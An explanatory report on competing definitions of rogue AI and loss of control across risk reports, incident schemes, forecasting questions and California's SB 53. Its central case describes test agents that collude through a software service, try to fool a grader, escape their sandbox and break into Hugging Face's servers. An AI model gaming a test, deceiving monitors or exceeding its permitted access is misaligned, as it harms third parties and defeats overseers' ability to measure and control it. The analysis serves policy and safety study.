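# What counts as rogue or uncontrolled AI: definitions in risk frameworks, laws, incident databases and forecasts

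## What do "rogue AI" and "loss of control" mean, and what depends on the wording?

"Loss of control" usually refers to events in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. "Rogue AI" is a looser phrase with two easily confused senses. It can mean an AI that no human controls, or an AI that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Risk reports, laws, accident databases and forecasting questions use both phrases but define them differently. The differences mattered little while the events were hypothetical, but that changed in July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

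An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, with little step-by-step human direction. Its developer is the organisation that trained the underlying model. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it and sets its task and permissions. These are often different parties, as when a bank runs an agent on a model it has rented, but in July OpenAI was both the developer and the operator.

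### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a target program through a specific weakness and retrieve a piece of hidden data as proof. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off safeguards that normally block such work. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose main connection to the outside was an internal service that supplied software packages. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, most of the activity came from a research model that it had trained for persistence and never meant to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in a more restricted form.

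Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that no model has ever solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and a researcher from Redwood Research. On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Agents stuck on impossible tasks found they could leave each other messages inside the software service. About 1,200 joined in, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had a way to produce the proof for any task without doing the work. They also believed that the grader would read their records and disqualify them for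 cheating, so they tried to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

While looking for a way round the grader, the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software service to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and got in with the help of login details that users had left publicly exposed. They ran their first commands on Hugging Face's machines on 11 July. About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's systems and copied four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July.

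Most of the agents stopped all at once early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face, whose AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion, dealt with the rest. Its staff closed the hole, replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and went to the police. The company still did not know whose agents these were when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July.

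OpenAI did not know either, although its staff had seen warning signs. On 27 June an alert led them to discover that agents under test were using the software service as a message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, staff took the service offline, fixed what they had found and resumed testing on 7 July. On 19 July, separate activity by agents inside OpenAI's own systems triggered a monitoring tool. The company connected this activity with Hugging Face on 20 July and halted the evaluation, then told the public on 21 July. By 23 July it had shut down all work on that family of models, except for one little-used version that staff found and stopped on 29 July.

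The agents' motive is less certain than the dates. An expert in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) compared them to a pupil who goes to the teacher's house to steal the answer key, and both companies first described the incident in similar terms. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. It had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, better evidence than anyone else outside OpenAI has published. However, its investigators had only six days on site and relied on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

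### Was this loss of control?

Many people immediately described the OpenAI incident as a case of rogue or uncontrolled AI. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that observers saw it as the first real-world case of a scenario researchers had long worried about. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, called it the first known case of a company losing control of its AIs so badly that they did what would be a serious felony for a human. The headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI, but OpenAI's published statement (2026) described an "unprecedented cyber incident" and did not use the word.

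Others gave a partial yes or a no. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, placed the event at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5 and stressed that nobody had specifically authorised the agents' actions. The law professor Kate Klonick saw an ordinary firm that had cut corners. Her *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) cites the security specialist Dan Guido, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

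OpenAI's technical report contains evidence for both sides. The agents found previously unknown flaws with no human operating them. But staff saw an early warning and let the run continue, and in later tests the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold once OpenAI restored the instructions and tooling of its commercial products. Klonick does not dispute that the agents got out, and 80,000 Hours grants that they did no major damage, so much of the disagreement is about which of the agreed facts should determine the label.

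Whether an event is called misuse or misalignment can depend on facts outside the event itself. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, and misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developer or operator did not intend. On 16 July, Hugging Face's account read like a case of misuse. The company wrote of an attacker and wondered whether the attacker had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or chosen a model without any. Five days later OpenAI came forward, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI now describes the agents' behaviour as misaligned. Both descriptions cover the same 17,600 actions, but by the time of the second, people knew who had set the agents running and for what purpose.

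### Five points on which definitions differ

Authorisation is whether a person entitled to do so permitted the action or the deployment. OpenAI's staff permitted the test, and hacking within it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the models had orders to hack but no orders to leave the sandbox. The deployment was therefore authorised but the break-in at Hugging Face was not, so whether the incident counts as unauthorised depends on which of the two a definition covers. It also matters who gives permission. Only Hugging Face could have allowed anyone onto its servers, but if an OpenAI manager had ordered the break-in, the agents would have been obeying their operator and the case would have been one of misuse. The agents' own reasoning is also relevant, because METR found that some recognised the attack as outside their task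 and joined it anyway.

A second difference is whether an agent is pursuing its assigned aim, meaning the goal its operator gave it, or a goal it came to have some other way. An agent that breaks rules in pursuit of its assigned aim is a problem for the operator, but it has not abandoned the task. The July agents seem mostly to fit this description, since they were trying to get a passing score. That is why Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor, was wary of the word "rogue". Haggstrom's *Going rogue* quotes and disputes Buckley. But the agents did not clearly keep to the assigned aim in every respect. OpenAI wanted to measure skill, and a forged pass would have ruined the measurement. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which is hard to describe as pursuing the assigned aim.

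Recall is the power to stop a running agent and all its copies. OpenAI had this power, and its staff halted the evaluation about a day after the alarm, but nobody used the power in the eleven days before that. In SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, a critic named Hutchins complained that the company was not watching its models closely enough to stop them. OpenAI arguably never lost control if control means having the power to stop an agent, but it lost control for more than a week if control means being in a position to use that power, which requires knowing that something is wrong. Hugging Face never had recall, because it could shut the agents out of its own systems but could not stop them from running in OpenAI's.

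Recoverability differs from recall. It is whether people can regain control once they have lost it, and how hard that is. Some losses of control are easily reversed, while others may be permanent. Both companies recovered in July, but they had to do more than stop the agents. Hugging Face rebuilt machines. OpenAI rebuilt a whole computing cluster, locked away the research model and, by 80,000 Hours' account, put its largest planned training run on hold. The agents that set off the alarm on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, ran on a different model. They regained administrator access to OpenAI's software service with material that the earlier agents had left behind.

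The harm threshold is the least damage an event must do before a definition counts it. Similarly, a driver whose car insurance makes her pay the first £500 of any repair won't claim for a £200 scrape, so the insurer has no record of the accident. Whether the July intrusion counts depends on the threshold. It was a serious breach of a real company, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California's authorities said the event fell below the reporting threshold of the state's AI safety law. A definition with no threshold counts every agent that escapes a sandbox, even one that does nothing afterwards, while a definition that requires mass casualties counts nothing until it is too late for the count to serve as a warning.

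These points can occur in any combination, so a definition has to specify which are necessary. What happened in July counts as a loss of control if lack of permission is enough, but not if the loss must also be beyond repair.

### Who needs a definition, and for what

The right definition depends partly on its purpose. A risk taxonomy helps a government or company decide which dangers to guard against. It needs to include dangers that have never occurred and to separate those that call for different remedies. For example, checks on customers may catch a criminal who rents a model, but they do nothing about a model that cheats on its developer's own test. Some imprecision in the categories is tolerable, and is a smaller mistake than leaving a danger out. An agent that seizes a server for its own purposes and one that seizes it to pass a test can share a category if the same safeguards would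 stop both.

An incident scheme sorts past events, usually to count them and look for trends. Its basic terms come from safety engineering. An incident is an event that did harm, a hazard is an event or condition that could lead to harm, and a near miss is an event that almost did harm. The events of July included all three. The break-in at Hugging Face was an incident. A sandbox depended on a shared software service, and that weakness was a hazard even before any agent exploited it. The near miss was tampered software that one agent planted where OpenAI's own systems could have picked it up. The company found no evidence that any of them ran it.

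Above all, such a scheme should lead two people who read the same reports to classify the event the same way, and let them reclassify it when better reports come in. Someone cataloguing the intrusion on 16 July would have recorded an unknown attacker. On 21 July they would have recorded a developer's test gone wrong, and on 26 August, when METR published its findings, some 700 agents and a different motive. The scheme also needs a rule for what counts as one incident. OpenAI says that the activity in its own systems played no part in the chain of events that led to Hugging Face, so a cataloguer could reasonably record one incident or two, and that choice would change the trend line.

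Forecasting questions are the strictest of the three. Forecasters estimate the probability of a future event, and on a fixed date someone who may not know what the question's author meant has to settle it as yes or no, using the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide the answer. A taxonomist can revise a category later and a cataloguer can correct an entry, but changing a question's terms after people have staked money or reputation on it is unfair to some of them.

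Suppose a forecasting question written in June 2026 had asked whether an AI agent would escape its developer's control by 15 July. The agents were inside Hugging Face by 11 July, but the public had heard nothing by the 15th. The question would resolve yes if its criteria went by the date of the event and the resolver waited for the news, but no if they required public reports by the deadline. If the criteria depended on whether the agents were still pursuing their assigned aim, the resolver would have had little evidence before METR's report in late August, and there would have been some room for argument after it. Question writers therefore have a reason to prefer criteria that anyone can check, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money. But a question about July that required even one death would have resolved no, regardless of how many servers the agents had reached.

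## How do researchers and international reports define loss of control?

Most published definitions of loss of control come from risk taxonomies and research agendas. They give governments a fair idea of what to worry about, but few are precise enough for two readers to agree on whether a particular event qualifies. They leave some of the five points open and address others with vague words such as "extremely" and "adequately".

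### The main definitions

The best-known definition comes from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The wording has changed with every edition. In the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), loss of control meant that society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents. In the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), it meant that one or more AI systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control" and that people have "no clear path to regaining control". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) kept the first half of that definition but changed the second to say that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

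The 2026 wording includes losses of control that people could reverse, but only with great difficulty and expense. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out that the earlier phrase "no clear path" left it unclear whether such losses counted. (Stix was also in the writing group for the 2026 report.) It remains unclear how much is "extremely costly". After the July intrusion, OpenAI rebuilt a computing cluster and reportedly put its largest planned training run on hold, which would be expensive for almost any company. Bengio and colleagues explain that they have particularly severe scenarios in mind, so they would almost certainly exclude the July intrusion, but someone who had only their one-sentence definition could argue that it qualifies.

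The word "anyone's" also matters because it means that stealing an AI system and directing it does not count as a loss of control. The thief controls the system, even if the original operator no longer can.

The Singapore Consensus is a set of research priorities agreed at international meetings of scientists, companies and government bodies. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as cases where advanced AI systems "come to operate outside of human control, with no clear path ...". It adds that people might cede control passively, or AI systems might actively undermine it in pursuit of their own goals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) keeps this definition but drops a reference to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that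 can do most cognitive work as well as humans. It also says that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems, or AI systems might slowly gather economic, cultural and governmental influence.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior scientists from several countries, issued a statement in Shanghai in 2025. The statement, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, describes AI systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control, posing catastrophic and existential risks". It sets a harm threshold instead of the other definitions' condition about regaining control. The threshold is loose, since a system can pose a catastrophic risk without ever hurting anybody.

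*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the American policy research organisation RAND, shifts the emphasis from control to oversight. It defines loss of control as a situation in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" and the failure has "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, and they recommend that governments and developers agree on a shared definition.

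*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, is the only one of this group to include authorisation in its definition. It defines loss of control as a situation in which an AI system "diverges from authorized constraints" so far that its human operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes". The institute's summary of the report keeps only the first half of this definition, which covers many more cases. An agent that opens one forbidden file has diverged from its authorised constraints, but its operator may be able to put that right in a minute.

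| Definition | Authorisation | Assigned aim | Recall | Recoverability | Harm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Nobody controls the system | No clear way back | None |
| Bengio and colleagues (2026) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Nobody controls the system | Extremely costly or impossible | None in the wording |
| Singapore Consensus (2025 and 2026) | Not required; the 2026 text includes deliberate release | Not required | No human controls the system | No clear way back | None |
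| Shanghai statement (2025) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Nobody controls the system | Not mentioned | Catastrophic and existential risk |
| Somani and colleagues (2025) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Oversight fails to constrain the system | Not mentioned | Potentially catastrophic consequences |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues (2026) | The system must breach authorised constraints | Not mentioned | The operator cannot prevent or constrain outcomes | The operator cannot revert outcomes | Any undesired outcome |

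None of these definitions requires the agent to have abandoned its assigned goal. An agent that escapes to finish its task can qualify under all of them if it meets their other conditions.

Whether the July intrusion counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, it probably was not one, since OpenAI could stop its agents and eventually did. RAND's definition is harder to apply. Oversight clearly failed to constrain the agents and nobody at OpenAI intended the result, but whether the consequences were "potentially catastrophic" depends on what one thinks the agents might have done with administrator-level access at Hugging Face. Under the Institute for Security and Technology's full definition, the answer depends on how one interprets "revert". OpenAI could still constrain its agents once it knew what they were doing, but it could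 not undo the copying of four private code repositories.

### What "rogue" used to mean

Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". This definition sets only a threshold of potential harm, so an AI can meet it before it has done anything and without disobeying anyone. In Bengio's simplest scenario, a genocidal person builds such a system and orders it to destroy humanity. Most people would now call that case misuse.

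*Rogue AIs* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) defines rogue AIs by their goals rather than their behaviour, as "systems that pursue goals against our interests". Loss of control is what happens if such a system is more intelligent than people and they cannot steer it. "Rogue" therefore describes the AI, while "loss of control" describes the position people are in. This definition of rogue AI is difficult to apply because someone has to establish what an AI's goals are. One of the paper's examples is an AI that OpenAI researchers trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. It found that it could score more by circling and hitting the same three targets than by finishing the race. It is unclear whether the AI had a goal against the researchers' interests or followed the goal they had given it too literally. The same question arises about the July agents, which mostly pursued a passing score.

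METR used "rogue" in a third way in 2024, for AI agents that no person or organisation controls. The definition doesn't depend on an agent's goals or whether it causes harm, so a harmless agent that rents its own server is rogue if nobody controls it. An agent that attacks a hospital on a criminal's orders is not rogue, because the criminal controls it.

The two modern senses of "rogue" come from these last two definitions. METR's describes an AI that no human controls, and the one in *Rogue AIs* is close to describing an AI that acts against people's wishes. Bengio's older sense, which depended on catastrophe, has largely dropped out of ordinary use. In 2023 he was describing a future machine that could threaten the human species, but by July 2026 headline writers were applying "rogue" to test agents whose break-in injured nobody. The standard term in international reports is now "loss of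 control", which is also fairly recent. Most of the works that Stix and colleagues reviewed on dangers from future AI did not contain it.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that Slattery and colleagues first published in 2024 by pooling risks from existing taxonomies, does not choose one meaning of loss of control. One of its categories, grouped with the failures and limitations of AI systems, covers AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human goals or values. Other categories cover malicious use and people's loss of autonomy as they come to rely on AI. Separate causal labels record who acted (a human or an AI), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment.

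These labels are useful because they keep blame and motive out of the category itself, but some are hard to apply to the July break-in. An AI clearly acted, but the label for intent depends on whose intent it records, since the agents broke in on purpose and OpenAI did not intend them to. Timing is also hard to label, because the research model was never due for release while GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. No label records whether anyone could stop the agents or how hard it was to recover. The Repository didn't need those facts to classify risks, but someone using it to classify events would have to add them.

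### Where the literature divides

Stix and colleagues looked for a consensus that policymakers could act on but found none. The definitions they compared differed on three points.

Researchers differ on how capable an AI must be to cause a loss of control. Some seem to think it must be more intelligent than humans, and some write explicitly of superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". If the AI must be more intelligent than humans, the July agents could not have caused a loss of control, whatever they did.

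Another distinction is between control and oversight. Oversight is the ability to see and check what an AI system is doing, and control is the ability to direct or stop it. The two usually go together, but in July OpenAI had control without oversight, because it could still recall its system but did not know that it needed to.

The definitions also differ on whether the loss of control must be hard to reverse. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus both require it to be at least very hard to reverse. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers does not, and Stix and colleagues think its wording might already cover an AI that cheats on a test.

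They then collected scenarios to find out what people have in mind when they write about loss of control. From 130 works by universities, think tanks and government agencies, they kept every passage that explained step by step how an AI might bring about some outcome and that fitted at least one of four official definitions. This left 40 scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough for anyone to estimate the economic damage. The least damaging of the 12 would cost about $30 billion, and four end in human extinction. The others include pandemics, attacks on infrastructure and a large war.

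These figures suggest that the literature is mostly about disasters and barely covers events on the scale of July's. But the method exaggerates this somewhat. Scenarios were included only if their outcomes could be priced, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction is unusually easy to price. A scenario in which agents roam a company's network for a week and then stop would probably have failed the concreteness test, even if somebody had written one. A sample of 12 is also too small to show much about what researchers as a whole believe. Stix and colleagues used it to propose three degrees of loss of control, ranked by severity and persistence.

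### Aircraft, reactors and missing isotopes

Older industries have used the phrase "loss of control" for decades, but Stix and colleagues found that its meaning varies between industries, and even within them. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flightpath, or that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, or the loss of a licensed radioactive source. Car regulators use it for a vehicle that swings away from the path its driver intended. In cybersecurity, it can refer to unauthorised access to personal data.

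The aviation sense is much weaker than any definition in the International AI Safety Report. A plane that leaves its flightpath and returns a minute later was out of control for that minute, even if no one was hurt. By that standard, OpenAI lost control in July. Hugging Face also lost control in the cybersecurity sense, and would have done so even if the intruder had been human. The radioactive source differs from both cases because it does nothing itself, and is out of control only in the sense that its owner has lost track of it.

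Stix and colleagues concluded that these meanings are of limited use for AI, since none of these industries has had to deal with a machine that might itself drive the loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology drew nearly the opposite conclusion. It saw a common pattern in aviation, nuclear power and medical device accidents, in which complex systems behaved in ways their operators could not correct in time, despite extensive testing. On this view, loss of control is a familiar engineering problem that AI makes worse. Both views have some merit. The staff who let OpenAI's test continue after an early alert resemble people described in many industrial accident reports. But unlike an aircraft in a spin, the July agents tried to fool the system that would grade them.

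Safety engineers have a more general account of loss of control that applies across industries. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies one such method to AI. The method treats a workplace or a machine as a set of controllers, each of which keeps some process within limits called safety constraints. People have lost control of a process when it moves outside its constraints. This can happen even if every component, including the AI, works as its makers intended, because the combination may still be dangerous. In July, for example, the software service supplied packages to isolated machines as intended, but it also gave the agents a place to leave one another messages.

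On this account, losing control is normally a hazard, not a harm in itself. Barrett and colleagues report that another researcher, Gomez, disagrees and treats the loss as a harm in itself, partly because of its psychological effect on people. If Gomez is right, a harm threshold is redundant, because every loss of control would already have done some harm. Most definitions at least implicitly treat losing control as a hazard. The Shanghai statement, for example, would hardly need to mention catastrophe if losing control were bad enough by itself.

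### What people lose when they lose control

Few of these definitions say what control is. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make this their main criticism in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. The criticism is mostly fair, although the Singapore Consensus (Casper and Mindermann) is a partial exception. Its glossary defines control as "monitoring a system after it has been created and intervening where needed". Control in this sense lapses whenever people stop monitoring, so OpenAI lacked it for part of July. But the same document's definition of loss of control also requires that there be no clear way to regain control, and OpenAI had one. Under these two definitions, a reader could conclude that OpenAI was not in control of its agents but had not suffered a loss of control.

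Chin and colleagues argue that people want control so that they can get the things they care about. A farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be certain to happen anyway, or humanity could claim to control the sunrise. They call whoever sets the goals an "entity", which may be a person, a company or all of humanity, and they call the means it uses to reach them a "system".

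An entity needs four things to be in control. It must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. It needs a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and doing it. It needs enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which the paper calls requisite variety, a term from the study of self-regulating systems. And the goals of its parts must be compatible. If any of these fails, the entity loses some control.

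The main argument of Chin and colleagues is that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. This follows from the list above, which doesn't mention an AI taking over. Suppose that people flood the courts with evidence fabricated by AI. The courts can still set the goal of establishing what happened, but they no longer have the capacity to check everything that comes in, so they stop achieving it reliably. Every AI involved may have obeyed its user and shut down on request. In that case, most of the definitions above would not count this as a loss of control, even though the courts can no longer do what society needs them to do.

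The framework also helps clarify the argument about what happened in July, because people using it have to specify who lost control, and of what. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, and for some days it did not get a true measurement. Hugging Face wanted to keep intruders out of private repositories and failed. Both companies kept control at a higher level, since they could still investigate, repair the damage and carry on with their business. So Booth, who wrote that OpenAI had lost control, and Klonick, who saw an ordinary firm that had cut corners, could both be right about different goals.

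The definition is less useful for deciding what to count as loss of control. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control as they define it has long been possible and needs nothing close to superintelligence. Enough human forgers could also swamp a court. Because the definition covers both a court with too many forgeries and an AI that nobody can switch off, it doesn't distinguish new dangers from old ones. Chin and colleagues also let the people setting a goal decide what counts as "plausible" and "reliable", so two observers could follow the definition and still disagree about the same event. They might reply that they aimed to explain how people lose control, which does seem to be the stronger part of the paper, and they say explicitly that they are not trying to replace other approaches.

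### Losing influence slowly

Some researchers worry less about an AI escaping than about humans slowly losing control. Chin and colleagues discuss 2025 work by Kulveit and colleagues, who call this gradual disempowerment. In their scenario, companies, governments and cultural institutions rely on AI for more and more of what people used to do, until human preferences have little effect on how these institutions behave. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar path, in which humans gradually hand over control to groups of AIs that begin to misbehave only years or decades later.

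*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a small-scale loss of control that could happen inside a single office. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 14 specialists in AI, security and intelligence work about how outsiders might detect loss of control. It found that oversight tends to weaken as agents prove useful. The people in charge check the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and end up handing over decisions they never meant to. To detect this, an observer would have to study the people as well as the agent. The finding rests on expert judgement rather than measurement, so it does not show how common the problem is.

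Whether any of this counts as loss of control depends heavily on the definition. Bengio and colleagues call it "passive" loss of control and discuss similar scenarios in a separate section on human autonomy. Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out of their review because it is so uncertain. Casper and Mindermann include it by name, but it fits awkwardly with their definition, in which AI systems come to operate outside human control. In a gradual decline, each system might still do as its operator asks and stop when told to.

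Most of the five points fail to identify a case like this. People authorise every step, and the agents pursue their assigned aims. Somebody can recall each system, although recalling all of them at once might mean closing hospitals and banks. The harm is spread so thinly that it may never reach a threshold on any particular day. Only recoverability clearly applies, because a society that can no longer function without its AI systems would struggle to regain that ability. This is a good reason to include gradual disempowerment in a risk taxonomy, but the category is almost unusable in a list of dated incidents because it doesn't happen on a specific day.

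### The case for a narrow definition

Bengio and colleagues know that AI systems already misbehave, but they deliberately exclude this misbehavior from loss of control. Some experts think loss of control could end in human extinction, while others consider such outcomes implausible. Governments may have to prepare for it long in advance, even though its likelihood, nature and timing are unclear. A category meant to guide those preparations should be limited to the events that call for them. A chatbot that threatens its user and a coding agent that wipes a customer's database are real problems, but engineers can deal with both using ordinary methods. The 2026 report covers unreliable agents in a separate section.

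A defender of the narrow reading would add that a broad one makes incident counts misleading. Small failures are common, and they become more common as companies run more agents. If each one counts as a loss of control, the total will rise every year even if AI systems are getting easier to control, and nobody will be able to tell from it whether the severe outcome is getting closer.

There is also the matter of trust. Stix and colleagues warn of "crying wolf", by which they mean that people who keep hearing of losses of control that turn out to be minor may come to dismiss the whole idea as speculation. This matters most for emergency planning. A government that intends to take drastic steps once AI is out of control needs the declaration to be rare and believable. (Stix and colleagues do not themselves conclude that only the worst cases should count, and their three degrees are an attempt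 to keep the lesser ones without confusing them with the rest.)

A narrow definition may give no warning, because nothing would count as loss of control until control was almost beyond recovery. Its defenders answer that warnings should come from the ingredients of loss of control rather than from a count of cases. Bengio and colleagues list three: AI systems capable of undermining human control, a tendency to use those capabilities, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Casper and Mindermann similarly point to tests of whether models can copy themselves or resist shutdown. They describe the results as early evidence about components, not as evidence that current systems could cause full loss of control. On this view, what happened in July was not a loss of control, but it was very informative about all three ingredients.

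This definition works well as long as assessments of its components keep up with the technology. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents couldn't operate autonomously for as long as loss of control would require. They also found that models that showed the relevant behaviours in laboratory settings typically failed in basic ways or got caught. Five months later, OpenAI's agents got from an isolated test into Hugging Face's servers in three days.

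## Which events do laws count as loss of control?

The legal definition of loss of control determines which events a company must act on, usually by reporting them to a government office within days. California, which passed the first American law on the largest AI models, requires a report of a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, so the Hugging Face intrusion did not qualify. European rules cover some events in which nobody is hurt, and a bill in the US Congress would count any instance of an AI system disobeying an instruction.

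### California's four kinds of incident

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, with stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

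The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm.
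- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law defines "property" and "deploy" but not "loss of control". This may not matter much, because an injury is easier to establish than a loss of control and will often determine whether a developer has to report an event. Even a minor injury counts, so a developer would have to report an escaped agent that broke one person's finger. The developer would not have to report an agent that escaped and destroyed $900 million worth of data but hurt nobody, unless the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

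The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

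The wording on evading control is very broad. It doesn't require an agent to abandon its assigned goal, deceive anyone or be hard to recapture, so an agent that escapes its sandbox for an hour has evaded control. Most such events still fall outside the definition because the harm they could cause is too small.

### The Hugging Face intrusion under California law

Even if OpenAI's models were large enough for the law to apply, the July intrusion would not count as a loss of control, because there were no deaths or injuries. For the same reason, the category for model weights would not cover it, whatever the agents copied.

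The category for catastrophic risk is a closer fit. The agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, so their conduct met two of the three descriptions, and the law requires only one. But the damage fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. It would be a strained reading to say that the law requires only some harm from a catastrophic risk, since a risk of mass casualties has hardly materialised if there are no casualties. OpenAI's delayed training run may have been expensive, but a delay is not obviously damage to property.

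The remaining category, deception, is the only one that does not require anyone to suffer harm. The agents tried to fool a grader that they expected to check their records for cheating. Such a check would seem to count as monitoring by the developer, but OpenAI apparently never had one in place, and it is debatable whether an agent can subvert monitoring that doesn't exist. The category's wording could cover an attempt, because it refers to deceptive techniques that a model uses "to subvert" controls.

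The exception for evaluations probably would not have helped OpenAI. It applies only to the deception category, and only to evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, which overstates the exception. If a developer finds deception while testing for hacking, the state would arguably want to know.

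The last condition is that the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that lies about its score on a test doesn't obviously meet this condition. But these agents also broke into another company, and someone could reasonably conclude that similar agents might one day do a billion dollars' worth of damage. The law does not define how large an increase is "material", so the developer must make the first judgment when it decides whether to file a report.

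According to Pho, the state, whose emergency office receives these reports, said the hack did not meet the threshold. The hack caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, which is enough to rule out three of the four categories. It is less clear whether the hack fits the fourth category, deception, and the public had little evidence about deception before METR published its findings on 26 August.

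Even if OpenAI had been required to report the July incident, the public would have learned little from the report. Reports to the emergency office are exempt from California's public records law, and the office only has to publish an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027. OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after the company announced the incident. The reporting threshold matters more for incidents that companies don't disclose.

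SB 53 gives the state another way to learn about such risks. Large developers must regularly send the emergency office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and their published safety frameworks must cover the risk that a model gets around oversight. But in both documents, the company describes what it thinks could happen.

### How the threshold came to require harm

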